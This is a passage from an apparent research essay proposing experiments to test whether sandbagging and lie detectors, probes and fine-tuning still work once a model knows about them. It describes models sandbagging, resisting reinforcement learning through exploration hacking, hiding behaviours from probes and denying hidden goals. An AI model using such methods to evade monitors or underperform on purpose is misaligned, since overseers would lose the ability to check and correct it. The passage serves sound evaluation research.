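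This technique depends on the model misunderstanding its situation, so it could work less well on a model that knows about it. A model that knows evaluators plant convenient beliefs may distrust those beliefs, and Haroen and colleagues accept that very advanced models might do this. Noise and ordinary fine-tuning don't have the same weakness.

### Whether a model could resist

The models that researchers unlocked with noise or ordinary fine-tuning had learned to hide something from prompts and questions, but none was strategically trying to resist the unlocking method. The audit game's rules let the red team train its models against transcript analysis and prompting, but not against white-box detectors. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*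 (2026) similarly criticises the field for usually testing a detector on one sandbagging model that doesn't adapt.

The experiments also didn't compare models that knew about noise or fine-tuning with models that didn't. The claim that this knowledge would hardly help a model rests on the argument that a model can't control changes to its weights. That argument is stronger for some kinds of training than for others.

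In *supervised fine-tuning*, the evaluator supplies the answers. Training makes each token of those answers more likely, whatever the model would have written itself. In *reinforcement learning*, of which GRPO is one form, the model writes its own attempts, and training can only reinforce what it tries. If each attempt has a probability *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

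1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% if *q* is 1%, but only 0.1% if *q* is one in a million. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this effect in their locked models. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the models' hidden programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the weak model they imitated hardly ever found a correct solution.

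Those models weren't choosing what to try, but a model that understood its training might. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies this kind of resistance to reinforcement learning as a real possibility. A model has less influence over the outcome of supervised fine-tuning, because the training data contains good answers whether or not the model cooperates.

Supervised fine-tuning can still fail. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the training examples have to cover the tasks on which a model might sandbag. The blue team failed to meet this condition with Oak. A model might also recognise that somebody else wrote the example answers, as some models do with prefills, and learn to imitate them without changing how it behaves when it writes its own answers.

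Evaluators may also lack good examples for fine-tuning. Good answers to open-ended research problems are hard to write, and answers from another source may disrupt a reasoning model's thinking. For those tasks, evaluators may have to use reinforcement learning, even though its success depends much more on what the model chooses to try.

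## How to measure the effect of a model's knowledge now

Few studies of language models vary what a model knows about a technique while keeping everything else the same. Rovner did this with people in his polygraph experiment. Researchers can run a similar experiment on today's open-weight models, and in one way it is easier, because they can give different information to identical copies of a model. Several studies have tried parts of the design proposed below.

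### Five conditions

The experiment needs models that hide a known behaviour and harmless models that hide nothing. Researchers test both kinds under five conditions and apply the same techniques in each, such as direct questions, prefills, a judge that reads the chain of thought, probes and steering.

| Condition | What the model receives | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Only the task | None |
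| Told of a test | A sentence in the prompt saying that a test is under way | No information |
| Unrelated documents | Training on documents about another subject | No information |
| Method documents | Training on equally many documents of the same length that explain what a technique measures and how evaluators score it | Unrelated documents |
| Practice with feedback | Training in which some techniques' verdicts determine the reward | The same amount of training with rewards that don't depend on any verdict |

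In the practice condition, researchers also score the model on techniques it hasn't practised against, to see whether those still work.

Every condition should give the model the same reason to hide its behaviour. If only the informed models were instructed to keep a secret, nobody could separate the effect of the information from the effect of the instructions.

In a "no information" condition, the researchers tell the model nothing about the test, but the model may still suspect one. Donnelly and colleagues' model adds a § sign to its answer when it suspects an evaluation. On a standard multiple-choice exam, it added the sign to 99.7% of answers without being told it was being evaluated. On a set of harmful requests, it added the sign 5% of the time when the prompt didn't mention an evaluation and 94% of the time when it did. Telling a model about a test may therefore make a large difference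 on some tasks and none on others.

Researchers should also estimate how often the uninformed models recognise the test. They can't yet do this reliably from activations. Donnelly and colleagues tried a relative of the logit lens, probes, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The best version of each method reached a median AUC of only 0.63 to 0.72 across four sets of prompts. Asking the model in a separate copy of the conversation is simpler, but the question itself may suggest the idea of a test.

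### Why some models read unrelated documents

Training can break a probe even if it teaches the model nothing about probes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A mathematical map from the new activations to the old ones, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning a small share of a model's parameters often made existing probes unreliable, usually because the signal had moved rather than disappeared.

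Other probes still work after much heavier training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models and applied them unchanged to later versions. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main set of prompts. Lie detectors may be more fragile, because a lie depends on how the model's answer relates to its beliefs, whereas the harmfulness of a request is a property of the text the model reads. Researchers have to measure how much training degrades each technique.

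Suppose a probe's balanced accuracy is 0.85 when the model has been given no information, 0.72 after it is trained on unrelated documents, and 0.65 after it is instead trained on documents about the probe. Training in general accounts for 0.13 of the drop, and knowledge of the probe accounts for 0.07. Without the test on unrelated documents, researchers would have attributed the whole 0.20 to knowledge of the probe.

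Evaluators should score each probe as it was before the training, then again after refitting it to the trained model. The old probe shows what would happen to an evaluator who didn't notice the change, and the refitted one shows whether the information is still available. Evaluators should also check the old threshold separately, because it can start to produce more false alarms while the AUC stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures this by running the same prompts before and after an update.

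### Teaching a model with synthetic documents

Researchers could explain a technique in the prompt, but then the explanation would be part of every test and the model might treat it as an instruction. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* puts the knowledge into the weights instead. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe the procedure:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true.
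2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then specific ideas for each type.
3. Have it write the documents, then criticise and revise them.
4. Put a fixed tag at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Train the model to predict the text, as in its original training, but not to predict the tag.

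Each fact had 40,000 training documents of about 500 tokens, at a cost of about $80. Models usually came to believe the fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Models trained on paraphrases of one text could answer direct questions about the fact, but models trained on varied documents were much better at using it in other tasks.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a small version of the method-documents condition. Before implanting false facts, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning. The model believed the false facts as strongly as it did without this training. This is one of the few direct tests of whether knowing about a technique weakens it. But paraphrases produce shallower knowledge, so the model may have been able to describe the technique but not recognise it in use.

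The tag and the web pages in step 4 keep the model from bringing up the new fact where it doesn't belong. Without them, Slocum and colleagues' models often mentioned it when answering distantly related questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training also biases a model's activations towards the subject of the training, and that using fewer documents or adding unrelated text reduces the bias.

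A bias of this kind could mislead a probe. After a model has read thousands of pages about lie detectors, its activations may reflect the topic of deception even when it answers honestly. The unrelated documents should therefore cover an equally narrow topic, such as a method of testing drinking water. In a stricter comparison, half of the models would read about one lie detector and half about another, and researchers would score every model with both. All the models would then have read about lying, and would differ only in which detector they know about.

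Documents can also change how a model behaves. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports that documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could make a model do it more or less often. The method documents should therefore explain the measurement and scoring but leave out how other models respond to the test. Researchers should also check that the hidden behaviour is equally strong in every condition, because a lie detector can't detect lies if the model has stopped lying. They could, for example, use a classifier that rates the behaviour from 1 to 10, as in *AuditBench*.

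### Checking that the model has the knowledge and uses it

If documents about the method make no difference, the technique may be robust, or the model may have learned little from them, like some of the men who read Rovner's booklet.

Asking the model about the technique is the easiest check, but the model can pass by reciting what it was taught. Slocum and colleagues therefore also used tasks that depend on a fact without mentioning it. They taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F, then asked it to write a program for a smart oven. To test knowledge of a lie detector, researchers could show the model two transcripts and ask which one the detector would score higher. They could check the answer by running the detector, and compare the model's accuracy with that of a copy given unrelated documents.

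A model might pass this check and still not apply the knowledge during a test. When told of an evaluation, Donnelly and colleagues' model followed its rule on most question-and-answer tasks. On two sets of agentic tasks whose prompts also mentioned the evaluation, it added the sign only 6.3% and 0.4% of the time. Researchers should therefore check whether the model uses the knowledge in the same format as the test, for instance by searching its chain of thought for references to the technique.

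Researchers should report results for all models, including those that failed the check. Models that learn well from documents may also be more capable in general, so dropping the others from one condition would make the comparison unfair.

### Whether the model believes what it denies

A lie detector's accuracy means little if the model in the test isn't lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three ways a model can make a false statement without deliberately deceiving anyone.

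A model may give a false answer because of a reflex, role-play or a change of belief. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it may only have learned to connect the name with wrong answers, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Role-play may explain a result from one benchmark, which casts the model as a US Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility and has the president ask about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. In another case, a prompt identified Gemini as a different model, Qwen, and it was hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

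In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed anything contrary to what they said.

| Family | Hidden behaviour | Evidence of a contrary belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | Imitate a weaker model unless given a password | None sought |
| Sandbagging audit game | Similar, with distracting habits | None sought |
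| AuditBench | 14 behaviours, such as flattery | None sought |
| Secret word | Gives hints but never says the word | The word never appeared in training, but the model may have learned a pattern of hints |
| Hidden instruction | Follows an encoded instruction and denies understanding it | Follows new instructions, but possibly by habit |
| Soft trigger | Underperforms when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase | Responds to new phrases, but they resemble the training phrases |
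| Gender secret | Assumes the user's gender and denies knowing it | Uses the gender in new situations |

The first three families may still be good tests of whether an auditor can find a behaviour, but they are poor tests of a lie detector because nobody knows whether it should report a lie. The researchers who built the audit game's models wrote that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

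Even the gender models were less consistent than they seemed. Cooney and colleagues tested them on new tasks where gender mattered but nobody asked about it, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The original model trained to believe that the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own versions used the intended gender in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Their model that deliberately fails at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. A model doesn't need to score 100%, because it can often give a reasonable answer without using the belief.

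These tasks are the best available check for the proposed experiment, and researchers should repeat them in every condition. If document training weakened the belief, the detector's accuracy would fall for a reason unrelated to the model's knowledge of the detector.

No check fully solves the problem, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can include only models whose beliefs they can confirm, and those may also be the easiest to catch. For example, if they confirm beliefs by reading the chain of thought, they can't tell whether a detector catches lies in general or only lies that the model writes about. They should therefore include some models whose beliefs they confirmed only from behaviour, and report the results for those models separately.

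### Models that confess to nothing

Many model organisms, including AuditBench's, are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary model yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and behaviours that nobody had trained into it. It falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of the questions, depending on the set.

| Questions about | False confessions, Llama 3.3 70B | False confessions, other ordinary models |
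|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives | 4 of 22 | Not reported |
| Sandbagging | 3 of 11 | 0 of 11 for Gemma 3 27B and two OpenAI models, 6 of 11 for Llama 3.1 8B |
| Four AuditBench behaviours | 31 of 160 | 1 to 4 of 160 for two Qwen models |

The first two sets are small, and the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 11 runs from about 6% to 61%. But the model said "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret one, which suggests that its answers weren't real self-reports. A version that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective gave the same two answers, and also claimed to have a secret plan to take over the world.

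With such a model, direct questioning would have a specificity of only about 0.8 even before the model was taught anything. Its confessions would also be poor labels for training or testing another detector. If document training then made the model more likely to say "no" to everything, it would make fewer false confessions as well as fewer true ones, which might look like resistance. The Qwen models are a better starting point, and researchers should ask the harmless versions the same questions as the lying ones.

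### False alarms, detection and resistance

Researchers also need to test harmless models, because knowledge may make honest subjects look guilty, as practice did with some of Rovner's innocent men. Suppose a detector starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, and the method documents reduce only its specificity, to 0.65. Researchers who test only lying models will see no change, although the share of honest models that fail has risen from 15% to 35%. A detector can react to a topic instead of the property it is meant to detect. Tsatsos's probes, for example, flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't.

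The experiment should score *detection* and *resistance* separately. To measure detection, researchers apply a technique in half of the trials, then ask the model in a separate copy of each conversation whether a technique was used. The other half shows how often the model says "yes" when none was. Resistance is how much accuracy the technique loses compared with the appropriate control, whether or not the model noticed it.

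It is unclear what it would mean for a model to detect a probe that only reads its activations. Reading them changes nothing in the model, so the model can at most guess that someone is doing it. Prefills, steering and added noise do change something the model could notice.

### How many cases

Suppose researchers want to know whether knowledge reduces a technique's accuracy from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>. They want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, using the usual 5% level of significance. The standard formula for the number of independent cases in each condition is

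*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²,

where *p* is the average of the two accuracies. For 0.85 and 0.65, the top of the fraction is about 2.90 and the bottom is 0.04, which gives 73 cases.

| Accuracy falls from 0.85 to | Independent cases per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 27 |
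| 0.65 | 73 |
| 0.75 | 250 |
| 0.80 | 906 |

To measure sensitivity and specificity separately, researchers need this many cases from lying models and as many again from harmless ones.

A hundred questions to one model are not a hundred independent cases. If the model has learned an unusually convincing denial, the detector may miss it every time. When *k* models each answer *m* questions, the number of independent cases is roughly

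*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* measures how similar the results are within one model, from 0 (no more than between models) to 1 (identical). Cooney and colleagues had 13 trained models. If *ρ* is 0.3, a hundred questions to each provide about 42 independent cases, and even unlimited questions would provide only 43. Reaching 73 would take 25 models with 20 questions each. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and researchers would have to estimate it in a pilot study.

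Researchers can use fewer models by testing the same ones in all five conditions and measuring each model's own loss. If these losses vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.25, 15 lying models give an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 0.20. Adding 15 harmless models would bring the total to 120 training runs, because each of the 30 models needs one run for each of the three conditions that involve training and one for the practice control.

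The models should come from several developers. Cooney and colleagues used only Qwen models, so a peculiarity of Qwen could affect every result. Similarly, Tsatsos warns that his confidence intervals are too narrow by an unknown amount, because he averaged eight results whose training data largely overlapped.

### What would count as survival or decay

Researchers should fix the criteria before they see the results. One reasonable rule uses the loss of balanced accuracy compared with the appropriate control:

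- The technique *survives* if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies below 0.10.
- It *decays* if the estimated loss is at least 0.10 and the interval excludes zero.
- Otherwise the result is undecided.

The limit of 0.10 is a judgement, and an evaluator who relies heavily on a technique might choose a smaller one. The rule should also apply to both sensitivity and specificity at the threshold evaluators use, since a gain in one can mask a loss in the other.

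Under this rule, it is harder to show that a technique survives than to show a large decay. With 73 cases in each condition and no observed loss, the interval for the loss would run from about −0.12 to +0.12, so the result would be undecided. For a technique with an accuracy of 0.85, showing survival takes about 200 independent cases per condition, or about 50 models if researchers measure each model's own loss.

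| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls once the prompt mentions a test | The technique decays with knowledge of being tested |
| Accuracy falls equally after both kinds of document | Training damaged the technique, and knowledge made no visible difference |
| Accuracy falls further after method documents | The technique decays with knowledge of the method |
| After practice, only the practised technique gets worse | Techniques kept out of training can still serve as a check |
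| After practice, other techniques get worse too, but not in the control | The model has learned a more general way of concealing its behaviour |
| Accuracy holds, but the model often detects the technique | The technique survives even when the model notices it |

Five techniques with four comparisons each make 20 tests, and one of them would probably look significant by chance. Researchers should therefore name their main comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result on new models.

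Practice can continue indefinitely, so researchers should measure a technique's accuracy in the practice condition several times during training. If accuracy is still falling at the last measurement, the technique does not count as robust to practice, even if accuracy has dropped by less than 0.10 so far.
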